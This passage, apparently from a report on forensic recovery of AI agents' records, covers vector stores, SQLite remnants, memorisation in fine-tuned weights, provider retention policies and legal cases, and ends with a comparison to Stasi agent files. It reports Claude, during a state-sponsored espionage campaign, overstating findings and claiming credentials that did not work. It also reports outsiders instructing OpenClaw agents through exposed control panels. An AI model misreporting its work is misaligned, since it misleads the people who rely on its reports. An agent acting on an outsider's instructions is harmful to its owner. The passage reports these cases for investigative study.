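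Niksarli and Baheti built a store that deliberately keeps old versions of a memory. Deleting a memory leaves it in the store and records when it stopped being current. They contrast this with standard vector stores, where an update replaces the old vector.

### Remnants in SQLite

If the text was in an SQLite database, the examiner should look there before attempting inversion. When a program deletes a row, SQLite normally marks the space as free and leaves the old contents in the file until it reuses the space. A row recovered from this space contains the exact words, including the numbers that inversion loses.

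In one common mode, SQLite first writes changes to a separate log and merges them into the main file later. Until then, the main file can still hold a row that the program has deleted, and the log can hold text that hasn't reached the main file. An examiner who copies only the main file could miss the deletion or the new text.

*Ghost Vectors* mentions that deleted data can remain in free pages, but gives no recovery rate. How much survives depends on how much has been written to the database since the deletion. If an agent has written to its database every few minutes since then, the chances of recovery are probably poor. Programs can also set SQLite to overwrite deleted content, and a full rebuild of the file removes the free pages.

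### Order, speakers and use

Even a complete retrieval database is a poor record of events. Searches match passages by meaning, so the passages needn't be in chronological order, and an entry's timestamp may show when the scaffold indexed the text. If a note changes, the scaffold can replace the note's passages and give old information a new date.

A passage may also omit the speaker. When the scaffold splits a long conversation, the line with the sender's name can fall in one passage and the request in the next. OpenClaw's labels for origin and source session help with this, but a vector alone has no such labels. If inversion yields "wants the delivery moved to Thursday", the examiner can't tell whether a contact or the owner asked for it or the agent suggested it.

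A passage can be in the database without the model ever having read it. The scaffold adds only the best matches to the context, so a passage that no search returned may have had no influence on the agent. The transcript is better evidence of what the model read, because it includes the results of searches the agent made through tool calls.

Repeating a search on the seized database may not return what the agent originally retrieved, because the store may have gained or lost entries since. Even deleted entries can affect the results, because an HNSW search still passes through them. Chakraborttii and colleagues compared an index that still contained 50 deleted vectors with one built without them. For searches close to those vectors, the two indexes returned different sets of results 95% of the time.

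## Training experiments: what ends up in the weights

Ordinary use does not change a model's weights. If an agent runs an openly published model, an examiner can therefore compare the seized weights file with the published one. An exact match means the file contains nothing about the agent's contacts, unless the maker's training data already mentioned them.

If the files differ, someone may have trained the model on records of the agent's past interactions. Experiments suggest that a model has ample room to store such information. But it often needs many repetitions to retain a detail reliably, and it tends to make up an answer when it hasn't retained one.

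### From a conversation to the weights

A provider can train on its users' conversations if its terms and the users' settings allow it. An agent's conversations would then influence a later version of the model, along with those of many other people, and the new weights would be on the provider's servers.

An operator who runs an open model can fine-tune it on the agent's own transcripts. A common method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), freezes the original weights and trains a small adapter. Xu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *How LoRA Remembers?*, give the output of an adapted layer as

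h = W₀x + BAx

Here x is the layer's input, W₀ contains the frozen weights, and A and B are two narrow matrices that training adjusts. Their narrow dimension, the rank, determines the adapter's size. The operator can keep the adapter as a separate file or merge it into the main weights.

Some systems change their parameters while they run. Besides Titans, Zhoubian and colleagues list TTT-E2E, In-Place TTT and Nested Learning, and name drift and instability among the main risks. *Instant Weight-Space Consolidation for Long-Term Memory in LLMs* (2026) compares several research systems that write a conversation into the weights, including one that retrains the model for each new question.

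Such systems seem to exist mostly in research so far. *Route to Remember* (Fang, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a paper largely from Amazon, describes the memory of production agents as "built almost exclusively from text". An investigator is therefore more likely to find an adapter that someone trained on purpose than a model that has been learning continuously from its interactions.

### Room for ten thousand contacts

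Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured capacity by training small models on random strings. Random strings have no pattern to learn, so a model can predict them better only by memorising them. The amount it memorises is

mem(X, Θ) = H(X) − H(X | Θ)

where H(X) is the information in the training data, in bits, and H(X | Θ) is what remains unknown to someone who has the trained model Θ. As the researchers added data, this amount rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83.

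Suppose an agent has 10,000 contacts and 1,000 bits of information about each. A random ten-digit phone number is about 33 bits, so 1,000 bits would cover a name, several numbers and handles, and a few facts. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the comparison is

10,000 × 1,000 = 10 million bits needed

8 billion × 3.6 = 28.8 billion bits available

The contacts would take up about 0.03% of the capacity. This figure is a long extrapolation, because the largest model in the researchers' table of capacities has about 7 million parameters. Other estimates of capacity are lower. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites one of about 2 bits per parameter for factual knowledge, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 in an experiment with random labels. Even at 0.8 bits per parameter, the model could hold the contacts more than 600 times over.

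An adapter has less spare capacity. At rank 16, adapting one 4,096 by 4,096 matrix takes 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072 parameters, so adapting two such matrices in each of 32 layers takes about 8.4 million. These can store 30 million bits at the higher estimate, which is enough for the contacts, but fewer than 7 million at the lowest. Neither estimate comes from experiments on adapters, so this is only a rough guide.

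Xu and colleagues trained adapters to return the right number for each name in a phone book. With ordinary fine-tuning, exact recall for Qwen3-8B was 2% at rank 1, 85% at rank 16 and 100% at rank 64, but for Llama 3.1 8B it was only 59% at rank 64. A modified method that concentrates training on poorly learned tokens raised Llama's recall at that rank to 100%, so how an adapter is trained can matter as much as its size.

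They also found that a model can have a low average error and still fail to recall a sequence. A model that always picks the likeliest next token will reproduce the correct one if it gives that token a probability above 0.5, because no other token can be more likely. Below 0.5, another token may be more likely. One wrong token also changes the context for all the tokens after it. A model could therefore have learned nearly all of a phone number and still give an investigator the wrong number.

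A provider's training data is so large that little capacity is left for any one conversation. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. If its capacity of 28.8 billion bits were spread evenly, each token would get about 0.002 bits and a 5,000-token conversation about ten bits, less than a third of the information in a phone number. Models don't spread their capacity evenly, though, and repeated text gets much more of it.

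### How often a detail has to appear

Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, measured how repetition in training data affects a model's recall of contact details. They mixed 800 email addresses and phone numbers into 75,000 other training examples, with each address or number appearing between one and 50 times. They then trained adapters for four models of 1 to 2 billion parameters, in three passes over the data. Afterward, they gave each model the text that had preceded an address or number and checked whether its answer contained that address or number.

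One experiment used the same 50 details at every level of repetition. Gemma 2 recalled none of them when each appeared once in the training data, 36% at five appearances, 90% at ten and 98% at fifty. Training made three passes over the data, so the model processed a detail that appeared ten times 30 times in total.

The other models needed different amounts of repetition. In the main experiment, Llama 3.2 recalled 16% of the details when they appeared five times and 64% when they appeared ten times. Gemma 3 recalled almost none at ten appearances and 62% at fifty. VaultGemma, which was originally trained with a privacy-protecting method, recalled 46% at fifty.

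Fine-tuning on an agent's transcripts would thus be more likely to leave traces of regular contacts than of occasional ones. OpenClaw's February version recorded the sender's handle with each Telegram message, so the handle of someone who wrote fifty times would appear in the transcripts at least fifty times. A courier who wrote once would probably leave nothing that an investigator could recover from the weights, even if that message was the most important one.

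The training method can also prevent recall. When Noor and colleagues repeated the experiment with differential privacy, which limits each training example's influence and adds random noise, they recovered none of the details in 9,600 attempts. But the models became worse at their ordinary tasks. Llama's accuracy on a test of logical inference, for example, fell from 79% to 47%.

An examiner who already has a document can use a statistical test to look for signs that it was in the training data. The test relies on models' tendency to predict text they were trained on slightly better than similar text they were not. In the main experiment without differential privacy, the test's scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.74, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For several models with other training settings, the scores exceeded 0.96. The test was hardly better than chance at predicting which details the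 model could reproduce.

Testing whether a text was in a model's training data might help confirm that an operator trained an adapter on a particular transcript. It is less promising for a provider's general model. Morris and colleagues predict that most modern models have had too much training data for such tests to be reliable on an average text.

### Fine-tuning compared with retrieval

Several studies compare training a model on new information with letting it look the information up. *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on multiple-choice questions about events in 2024, which were too recent for the models to know. *Harness the Memory* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven memory methods on the same histories, including the long dialogues of the LoCoMo benchmark. Fang and colleagues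 tested recall of eight simulated users' conversations, with more than a hundred sessions per user.

| What the model had to recall | Fine-tuning, score out of 100 | Retrieval, score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Events of 2024, after training on articles | 32–39 | 65–75 |
| Events of 2024, after training on questions and answers | 81–88 | 65–75 |
| Long dialogues, Qwen3-8B | 38 | 56 |
| Users' histories, ordinary fine-tuning | 37 | 48 |
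| Users' histories, distillation | 60 | 48 |
| Users' histories, distillation, 80 sessions later | 32 | 40 |

Training on the articles themselves barely helped. The untrained models already scored 28 to 33, and guessing would give 25. Training on questions led to high scores, but some of the improvement could come from practice with that kind of question. The training and test questions came from the same collection of articles, though different models wrote them, and the fine-tuned model only had to choose among four options.

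The distillation in Fang and colleagues' study trains a model to answer without the user's history as it would with the history in its context. For each question q, the model in training generates an answer y, and the method minimises

Σᵢ KL( π₀(· | q, M, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁) ‖ π(· | q, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁) )

Here π₀ is the original model with the history M in its context, π is the model being trained, without M in its context, and KL measures how much their next-token predictions differ. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data scored 23 points lower, so a poor result with one training method doesn't show that weights can't hold a user's history.

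Retrieval overtook distillation, however, on questions about material more than about twenty sessions old. *Externalise the Memory* (2026) also reports an advantage for retrieval, in tests of an agent that acts in an environment. In a preregistered comparison, the agent's success rate was 23 percentage points higher with retrieval than with the memories trained into its weights.

An operator who wants an agent to remember its contacts therefore has little reason to rely on fine-tuning alone. If investigators find an adapter, there is a good chance that a text store is, or was, kept nearby.

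### Facts a model can recite but not use

O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, taught Qwen3 models invented facts, such as "Zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C". In one version of the training they repeated the statement in two fixed formats, and in the other they used 24 varied examples, including paraphrases, questions with answers, and consequences of the fact.

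Lenient grading accepted any correct statement of the fact, while strict grading required an answer to the actual question. For example, a model asked whether a Zorvathine container would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen might correctly say when the metal melts but never conclude that the container would melt. Lenient scores were 26 to 28 percentage points higher than strict ones after training on repeated statements, and 3 to 4 points higher after training on varied examples. Training on the repeated statement for eight times as many steps didn't consistently improve answers to questions that required using the fact.

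The direction of a question can matter too. O'Neill and colleagues cite work by Berglund and colleagues on the "reversal curse", in which models that learn "A is B" fail to learn "B is A". Training makes certain tokens more likely to follow others, rather than creating an entry that the model can look up in either direction. A model that has learned "@north_quay runs the harbour deliveries" might complete that sentence but fail to name @north_quay when asked who runs them.

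A wrong answer or a refusal is weak evidence that the information isn't in the weights. Fang and colleagues found that training on raw dialogue transferred poorly to answering questions. An adapter trained on unedited transcripts would probably respond better to text resembling those transcripts than to an investigator's direct questions.

### Why invented answers look like memories

A model answering from its weights computes probabilities for the next token whatever the question, and the most likely continuation of "her salary is" is a plausible salary. It has no stored text to search, whereas a retrieval system can search its text and report that it found nothing relevant.

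Deng (2026), in *Substrate Asymmetry in User-Side Memory*, measured the difference with 50 invented people. He trained a separate adapter on each person's conversation history and gave a retrieval system the same histories. When asked about things the person had never mentioned, such as a peanut allergy, the retrieval system answered 99% of the time that the subject had not come up, while the adapters did so 8.7% of the time. Only the retrieval system had been instructed to say when it found nothing relevant, and the adapters' figure rose to 53.3% with similar instructions.

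The adapters were better than retrieval at recalling facts that the histories did contain. Deng's results table gives 73.7% for the adapters and 35.3% for retrieval, although his introduction gives 56.3% for the adapters.

Suppose an investigator asks an adapter without those instructions 200 questions, half of which the history answers. At the higher recall rate, the adapter would answer about 74 of those 100 correctly. It would also invent answers to about 91 of the 100 questions about things that never came up. Even if it declined to answer the 26 remaining questions that the history covers, only 45% of the answers it gave would be right.

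Deng then switched off part of each adapter in the model's layers 21 to 35. The share of absent facts that the model recognised as absent rose by 33 percentage points, but its recall of real facts fell by 20 points. Some weights therefore seem to support both recall and invention, which helps explain why the two are hard to tell apart.

Fang and colleagues' model produced exact salaries and body weights that were not in its training data. When they repeated a question after later training sessions, the made-up value often changed. If an operator saved several versions of an adapter, an investigator could ask each one the same question and be suspicious of answers that change, although a stable answer could still be wrong.

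The model's confidence was little help in finding its wrong answers. One confidence measure scored 0.92 at detecting whether the user's history contained an answer to a question, where 0.5 is chance, but only 0.52 at detecting whether the model's answer was wrong. Checking each answer against a text store and replacing those it didn't support worked better, raising overall accuracy from 59.9% to 66.1%, but this check requires the text store, and an investigator who has that can read it directly.

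### What later training does to earlier facts

New training can damage what a model already knows. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, taught a model with 1.3 billion parameters 1,000 trivia facts in sequence, then tested the general knowledge it had before. Full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, lowered its score by 89%, and training a LoRA adapter lowered it by 71%.

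It fell by only 11% with a method that updates a few parameters at a time. The model has a layer of about a million memory slots, and for each batch of training text the method changes only the 500 or so slots that the text activates unusually strongly. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds such layers to existing models and also reports little forgetting. Most open models don't have these layers, so an operator would have to add them first.

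An investigator would be more interested in whether newly learned contacts survive the next round of training. O'Neill and colleagues taught a model twenty facts one after another, then asked it about the first nineteen. It answered 1% of the questions correctly when trained on repeated statements and 46% when trained on varied examples. With a second set of facts, the figures were 3% and 37%.

In another experiment, researchers taught a model one fact and then ten more. How they taught the later facts had the most effect on whether the model retained the first. It later answered 8 to 9% of the questions about the first fact if the ten were taught with repeated statements, and 44 to 48% if they were taught with varied examples. How the first fact was taught made no clear difference. The researchers note that repeated statements also changed the weights more, which may account for some of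 the forgetting.

An adapter that an operator retrains every week would therefore probably be most reliable about recent contacts. The agent's earliest contacts could be almost impossible to recover from it, even if they were once in the training data.

### Forgotten and supposedly removed facts

A model can retain traces of a fact even when it can't answer questions about it. O'Neill and colleagues found 54 cases in which a model failed every question about a fact it had learned earlier. Learning the fact had made the model more likely to produce the original statement, and in the median case 69% of that increase remained. Of the 327 wrong answers in these cases, 225 contained something from a fact the model had learned later, so the newer facts may have interfered with recall. But the researchers didn't show that anyone could recover the older facts without already knowing them.

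Machine unlearning is an attempt to remove particular information from a model without training a new one from scratch. The evidence here comes from a related technique, editing single facts. O'Neill and colleagues cite two studies of it. Patil, Hase and Bansal (2024) recovered supposedly deleted facts from a model's internal states or by rephrasing the question. Holmov and colleagues (2026) reversed more than 70% of the edits they tested by disabling fewer than 10% of the edited weights.

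An operator's statement that a model no longer contains certain information is therefore weak evidence. However, these tests concerned edits to individual facts, so they don't establish how much of an agent's history an investigator could recover after someone had tried to remove it. Han and colleagues compared types of memory and rated memory in model parameters weakest in its support for auditing and deletion.

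### Weights as files

Saved weights are ordinary files, so they survive a power cut and anyone with access can copy them. A model with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. The rank-16 adapter in the earlier calculation would be about 17 megabytes, small enough to email. Investigators may therefore find a copy in a backup or on another machine after the original is gone.

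Systems that update parameters while running may be an exception. If the software keeps the changes only in working memory, a power cut erases them along with the KV cache.

Old copies can be more useful than the latest one, because they may still contain facts that later training has obscured. If an operator kept a dated adapter from each round of training, an examiner could estimate when a contact entered the records by finding the first version that reliably recalls that person.

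Facts stored in the weights have no dates or sources attached. An answer from the weights might name a contact correctly without showing when the agent dealt with that person or which message the name came from. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) points out that the space occupied by records in an external store can be measured, but the amount of memory held in parameters can't be directly observed.

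### The training set as a record

Fine-tuning requires a training set, and if that file survives, it is nearly always a better record than the weights. An examiner can search it for a name, read the exact wording and count how often someone appears. If it contains transcripts, it may also include senders, dates and tool calls. It may still hold months of transcripts that an operator copied into it before the agent's software deleted the originals.

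A training set can also mislead an examiner, because good training data often departs from what was said. Fang and colleagues had a model extract the main points of each session as dated sentences, then generate several kinds of question and answer from each point. Some ask for the same fact in different words, so the number of times a contact appears may be a poor guide to how often that person wrote. Others ask about things that never came up, to teach the model to decline. A third kind states a fact wrongly and has the model correct it. An examiner who searched the file for a name and read only the matching line could mistake the deliberately false statement for something the agent had recorded.

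## Provider documents and reported cases: copies held away from the agent's machine

If an agent uses a hosted model, the provider receives its assembled context at every step, often including the long-term memory file, even when the operator keeps transcripts, memory files and adapters on one machine. Whatever the provider keeps is still there after someone seizes or wipes the agent's own disk.

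The provider may hold saved computations, stored responses, logs for detecting misuse and billing records. Providers publish retention periods for many of these, but a published period describes policy and doesn't show when the data is actually gone. Deleted data can sometimes be recovered, as Chakraborttii and colleagues did with deleted vectors.

### Prompt caches

Prompt caching is the providers' term for reusing a KV cache between calls. According to OpenAI's prompt caching guide, the cache holds key and value tensors (arrays of numbers), not the tokens themselves. For GPT-5.6 and later models, an entry lasts at least 30 minutes, or at least 12 hours if the developer pays more, and OpenAI may keep it longer. OpenAI's page on data controls states that the company may store the tensors in encrypted form on the GPU machines but does not retain them after 24 hours.

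Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through Azure, describes two kinds of cache. Azure usually clears an in-memory cache after five to ten minutes without use, and always within an hour of the last use. It can keep an extended cache for up to 24 hours by moving cached tensors to storage on the GPU machine when memory is full. Models newer than GPT-5.4 support only the extended kind. Anthropic keeps its cache in memory and deletes it promptly after it expires, according to *API and data retention*. DeepSeek stores its cache on disk and keeps it longer.

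Under these policies, most caches would be gone within a day of the agent's last call. An investigator who acted in time would still need the provider's help to read one. A provider with logs could supply the text directly, so the cache would matter mainly where no logs exist.

OpenAI warns developers about "cache-hit probing", in which someone submits candidate prompts and learns from the reported cache hits whether the same text was already cached, without seeing the cache's contents. In principle, an investigator with lawful access to the owner's account could use this method to check whether the agent had recently processed a known document. But the match must begin at the first token and cover at least 1,024 tokens, so the investigator would need the agent's exact instructions and tool definitions.

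### Logs and stored conversations

OpenAI's abuse-monitoring logs may contain prompts, responses and the results of automated classifiers that check for misuse. OpenAI keeps these logs longer than usual if the law requires it or if the company needs them to prevent harm. It separately stores the data that a feature needs to work, which it calls application state. The Responses API, an interface that agents can use to call OpenAI's models, stores responses by default unless a developer turns this off.

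Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* says that the company normally deletes API data within 30 days, while *API and data retention* says that it doesn't retain conversation content by default, except for its most capable models. Those models, including Claude Fable 5.2, require 30 days of retention.

| Copy on the provider's side | Stated retention |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's abuse-monitoring logs | up to 30 days by default |
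| Responses stored by OpenAI's Responses API | at least 30 days by default |
| OpenAI's conversation objects, hosted agents and uploaded files | until deleted |
| Inputs and outputs of Anthropic's most capable models | 30 days |
| Chats that Anthropic's classifiers flag as violations | up to 2 years |
| Classifier scores for those chats | up to 7 years |
| Transcripts of agents that Anthropic hosts | until deleted |

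A flagged conversation can therefore be kept almost two years longer than an ordinary one. This helps investigators only if the classifier flagged the conversation they need. It probably wouldn't flag a request to move a delivery to Thursday, even if the goods were illegal.

An operator who fine-tuned a model through OpenAI may have uploaded the training set. OpenAI keeps uploaded files until someone deletes them or they reach an expiry date the operator set.

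A 30-day log can also contain messages more than 30 days old, because each logged call includes the agent's context at the time. Suppose an agent operates from January 1 until investigators seize its machine on June 30, and the provider secures its logs on July 7. Calls from before June 7 may be gone, which leaves 23 days of activity. But if a conversation with @north_quay began in April and the scaffold hadn't yet compacted it, a call from June could include the April messages.

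The logged calls could also contain dated versions of the agent's memory file, MEMORY.md, including lines that the agent later replaced. This depends on the provider logging prompts in full, which OpenAI's wording allows for but doesn't guarantee.

The agent's search index can leave another copy with the provider. OpenAI says it logs embedding requests, such as those from OpenClaw, for up to 30 days. It lists no retention for audio transcription, so a voice note transcribed there should leave no copy with OpenAI until the scaffold includes the text in a call to the model.

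The company that made a model may not be the one to ask for records of its use. Anthropic says that when customers use its most capable models through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud's Agent Platform, the retained data stays in the cloud company's environment. AWS's *Data retention* describes several settings for Bedrock, including one that writes no requests or responses to durable storage and shares none with the model's maker. An investigator who finds Claude's name in a scaffold's settings should therefore also check the address where the scaffold sent its calls.

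### Billing records

A provider that charges by the token has to count tokens even if it keeps no text. OpenAI classes billing information and usage statistics as system data, separate from customer content. Azure returns usage figures with each answer, which give an idea of what a provider can count. In Microsoft's example, one call had 1,566 input tokens, including 1,408 from the cache, and 1,518 output tokens, including 576 for reasoning.

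An investigator could use such figures to establish when an agent was active and which account paid for it. A sudden drop in input tokens might mean that the scaffold had compacted a conversation or started a new one. The figures contain no names, so they can't identify a contact, but an investigator could use them to check a transcript found elsewhere. If the transcript contains forty calls from a night when the provider billed for four hundred, most of that night's calls are missing from it.

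### Agents that the provider runs

Some companies run the scaffold as well as the model, so they hold the full session record. One example is Claude Tag, Anthropic's agent for the workplace chat service Slack. According to Anthropic's *Data lifecycle and deletion*, a session transcript includes the messages Claude read, who sent them, attached files, search results, and everything Claude said and did. The transcript keeps both versions of an edited message and also keeps deleted replies.

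Slack and Anthropic each keep a copy of such a conversation, and Slack's copy follows the customer's retention settings. Anthropic's copy may still contain a message that its sender deleted from Slack, and it also includes tool results that never appeared there.

Turning Claude Tag off or letting the subscription lapse deletes none of its transcripts or memory, and Anthropic sets no automatic retention period for them while the product is in beta. A session that Claude stops using is archived with its full transcript. When someone has Claude forget a channel or workspace memory entry, earlier versions of that memory remain in storage. Some administrative actions delete the data, but copies can stay in backups for a limited period.

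A provider can also keep long-term copies of sessions that ran on a user's machine. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* describes a beta feature that lets companies with a Claude Enterprise plan retrieve their employees' session content for audits and legal requests. Anthropic stores these transcripts for six years by default, compared with 30 days for the files that Claude Code ordinarily leaves on the machine, so an employer might be able to obtain sessions that are no longer on an employee's laptop.

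### Zero data retention

Some business customers have an agreement under which the provider doesn't keep their content. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI says it does not retain these customers' prompts or responses after processing a request. Customers need OpenAI's approval, so a private individual's agent is unlikely to be covered by such an agreement.

A provider may still keep some data under a zero data retention arrangement. OpenAI's conversation objects, hosted agents and vector stores can hold content when a customer with this arrangement uses them. OpenAI also keeps images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material. Anthropic makes exceptions for flagged content, legal obligations and, if the customer has enabled metrics logging, usage statistics from Claude Code.

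Anthropic's *Turn on data retention for a Workspace* states that turning on retention applies only to requests sent afterwards. If a company turns it on after discovering that an agent has misbehaved, the earlier calls remain unlogged.

Zero data retention makes some misuse harder to detect. A person might split a harmful project into many harmless-looking requests, and a system that checks each request and then discards it can't detect the pattern. On August 19, 2026, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing to address this. Its automated systems examine related interactions together while the content stays in storage that the customer controls. OpenAI was also developing a version that stores the content on its own servers, encrypted with keys that only the customer has. If the system detects a problem, OpenAI's staff receive the category and severity of the alert but not the text. Axios'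 *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic's 30-day rule for its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. OpenAI's data controls page now lists the feature as an option.

Anthropic has since adopted a similar design. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes automated monitoring of a "rolling window" of traffic that the customer can store in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys.

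Under ordinary zero data retention, the only log of the content may be whatever the agent's scaffold saved. The newer arrangements keep a second log for some period, but in the customer's cloud storage, and the provider may be unable to read it. OpenAI could confirm to an investigator that an account had triggered a certain kind of alert, but the investigator would have to get the conversation from the customer.

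### Self-hosted models and third parties

If the owner runs an open-weight model on the agent's own machine, no model provider receives the context, so no provider has a log to request. The prompts and the KV cache exist only on that machine and any other hardware the owner uses to run the model. Losing the scaffold's transcripts is therefore much more serious.

The companies an agent uses for messaging and payments also keep their own records. When @north_quay writes to an agent through Telegram, Telegram handles the message whichever model answers it. The company stores ordinary chats, including those with bots, on its servers. WhatsApp encrypts messages end to end, so it normally can't supply the text of a chat, but it does have information about the accounts. If the agent paid a courier, the payment firm will have the amount, the date and the receiving account. Anti-money-laundering rules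 generally require such firms to keep transaction records for at least five years, far longer than most of the providers' logs are kept.

A company that rents out the server will know who paid for it and when it was running, and may have backups of its disk. Tools add further records. OpenAI notes that data sent to an outside MCP server is subject to that server's retention policy, and Anthropic makes a similar point about websites an agent fetches pages from.

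A self-hosted model may not keep the agent's notes away from model providers. With OpenClaw's default settings, passages from the notes would still go to OpenAI for embedding even if a local model wrote all the replies.

Third-party records are often more trustworthy than an agent's own files, because neither the agent nor its owner can edit them. But each covers only part of an event. Telegram's record might show that the agent wrote to account 60417733 at 21:14, and a bank's record might show that it sent €200 eleven minutes later. An investigator could reasonably suspect a connection, but only a transcript or a provider's log is likely to show that the agent made the payment because of the conversation.

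### The order to preserve deleted chats

Reported cases show that copies of logs exist outside the agent's machine and sometimes become available. They can't show how often recovery succeeds, because providers and investigators who look for a log and find nothing have little reason to publish that.

The largest known case began with a copyright lawsuit by *The New York Times* and other publishers, who wanted ChatGPT's outputs as evidence. In January 2025 the court refused to order OpenAI to keep everything. On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, ordered the company to preserve and set aside all output logs it would otherwise delete, even if a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law might require it.

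OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) says the preservation order applied to ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and to API customers without zero data retention, so it covered many agents. The order didn't apply to ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu, or to zero-retention endpoints, where OpenAI had nothing to preserve.

The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), filed on October 9, ended OpenAI's general duty to preserve data as of September 26, 2025. OpenAI still had to keep what it had already set aside, except data from requests originating in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. It also agreed to keep preserving logs from accounts linked to websites the publishers had listed.

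In its update of October 22, 2025, OpenAI said the remaining data came from April to September 2025. The order dates from May, so the April material was probably content that users had deleted but OpenAI had not yet purged. At that time only a small legal and security team had access, and OpenAI had not given the data to the publishers or the court. A user who deleted a conversation in the summer of 2025 might reasonably have believed it was gone within 30 days. The case shows that a court can suspend a deletion policy for months, but it does not show that anyone later found a particular conversation in the preserved data.

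Preserved data can also be hard to use. *News outlets ask judge to sanction OpenAI in copyright case* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that on July 9, 2026, the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for allegedly hiding and destroying evidence. CADE Project's *New York Times-led group seeks sanctions against OpenAI in copyright case* adds that they accuse OpenAI of deleting billions of conversations or making them unsearchable. MediaPost's *Publishers Ask Judge To Sanction OpenAI* reports their claim that the company compressed tens of billions of logs on 24 occasions, which left them "functionally unavailable". These are the plaintiffs' allegations, not findings by the court. Compression alone doesn't destroy text, but an investigator must still be able to find one agent's conversations among billions of others.

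### What one provider reconstructed

In November 2025 Anthropic published an account of an espionage campaign it had detected two months earlier. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that had used Claude Code against about thirty organisations. Based on the group's use of Claude, Anthropic estimated that the AI had done 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at a few decision points.

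This is close to what an investigator would want from an agent file, since it covers targets, tasks and the division of labour. But it is limited to what a provider can see: what the operators asked, what the model answered and which tool results the scaffold returned. It leaves out what the operators did with other software or said to one another.

Anthropic reported that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes claimed to have obtained credentials that didn't work, so a count of successful break-ins based on Claude's summaries in the logs would be too high. The tool results in the same logs would be a better guide to what happened, and the victims' systems would be better still.

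### Stolen files and exposed control panels

Copies can also end up with people who had no right to them. Hudson Rock, a cybercrime intelligence company, found that malware had stolen files from one person's OpenClaw installation. The malware collected the agent's files in a general search of the computer for sensitive file types and certain folder names, and had no feature specific to OpenClaw. Hudson Rock's account doesn't date the infection.

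The thieves took the main configuration file, which contained the owner's email address and an access token, and a file with the device's private key. They also took the agent's instructions and memory files, including MEMORY.md. Hudson Rock infers that the memory files probably contained private messages and daily activities, but it shows only the instructions, so it's unclear from this case how much information about the owner's contacts was in the stolen copy. Hudson Rock doesn't mention session transcripts among the stolen files.

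Exposed control panels gave outsiders more direct access. On January 25, 2026, a security researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control interfaces open to the public internet, according to MITRE (2026), an American nonprofit that catalogues attacks on computer systems. The researcher used the configuration file to reach credentials for connected applications and gave the agent instructions through the chat interface. *Moltbot security alert exposed Clawdbot control panels risk credential leaks* (Constantinescu, 2026), which calls OpenClaw by an earlier name, reports that in multiple cases outsiders could also read full conversation histories from private chats.

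Neither source reports how many of those histories, if any, were copied. A copied conversation could survive even if the agent's disk were destroyed and the provider's logs expired. An investigator who obtained a copy would have to establish where it came from and whether it had been altered, for instance by comparing its message numbers with Telegram's records.

These cases also mean that a transcript found on the agent's own machine could contain real tool calls that the owner never requested. A person with the stolen token could connect to the agent if it was reachable from the internet, and the researcher who found the open panels could give instructions without stealing anything. Before attributing an instruction to the owner, an investigator would want to know whether the control panel was exposed on that date and, if connection logs still exist, which address the instruction came from.

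## Intelligence archives: which stores could serve as agent files

An investigator who has collected transcripts, notes and provider logs still has to work out who the agent's contacts were and what each did for it. Intelligence services keep this information in agent files. The archive of East Germany's foreign intelligence service is a good comparison because only parts of it survived, so prosecutors and historians have had to find out how useful an index of agents is without most of the files it refers to.

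### One spy, several records

The Hauptverwaltung A (HVA) was the foreign espionage branch of the Stasi, East Germany's Ministry for State Security. In *Die HV A und ihre Militärspionage*, Müller-Enbergs (2021) counts 4,778 staff at the HVA's end, about 1,550 agents in West Germany, and 13,400 collaborators in East Germany.

The HVA divided what it knew about an agent among several records. An F16 card listed a person's real name and personal details. An F22 card listed a case's type, cover name and the officers who ran it, but no real name. The two cards shared a registration number, which was XV 333/69 for a spy at NATO with the cover name "Topas". An officer who knew the cover name could find the case, then look for an F16 card with the same number. An outsider would need both indexes to match a name to a case.

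The number was more reliable than the cover name, because cover names changed and the HVA reused them. Rainer Rupp, a West German economist, had the cover name "Mosel" until 1979 and later "Topas". Ursel Lorenzen, another HVA source at NATO, had also started out as "Mosel".

The working file documented the case, including the agent's reports, instructions and meetings, and could run to thousands of pages. For its West German agents and some others, the HVA also kept a statistics sheet summarizing the case under standard items. Müller-Enbergs lists these items in *Über die Kunst, DDR-Spione zu enttarnen* (2005), an article for the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation. They include the agent's age, sex, home and workplace, who recruited the agent and where, the motive, and any espionage equipment the HVA had supplied.

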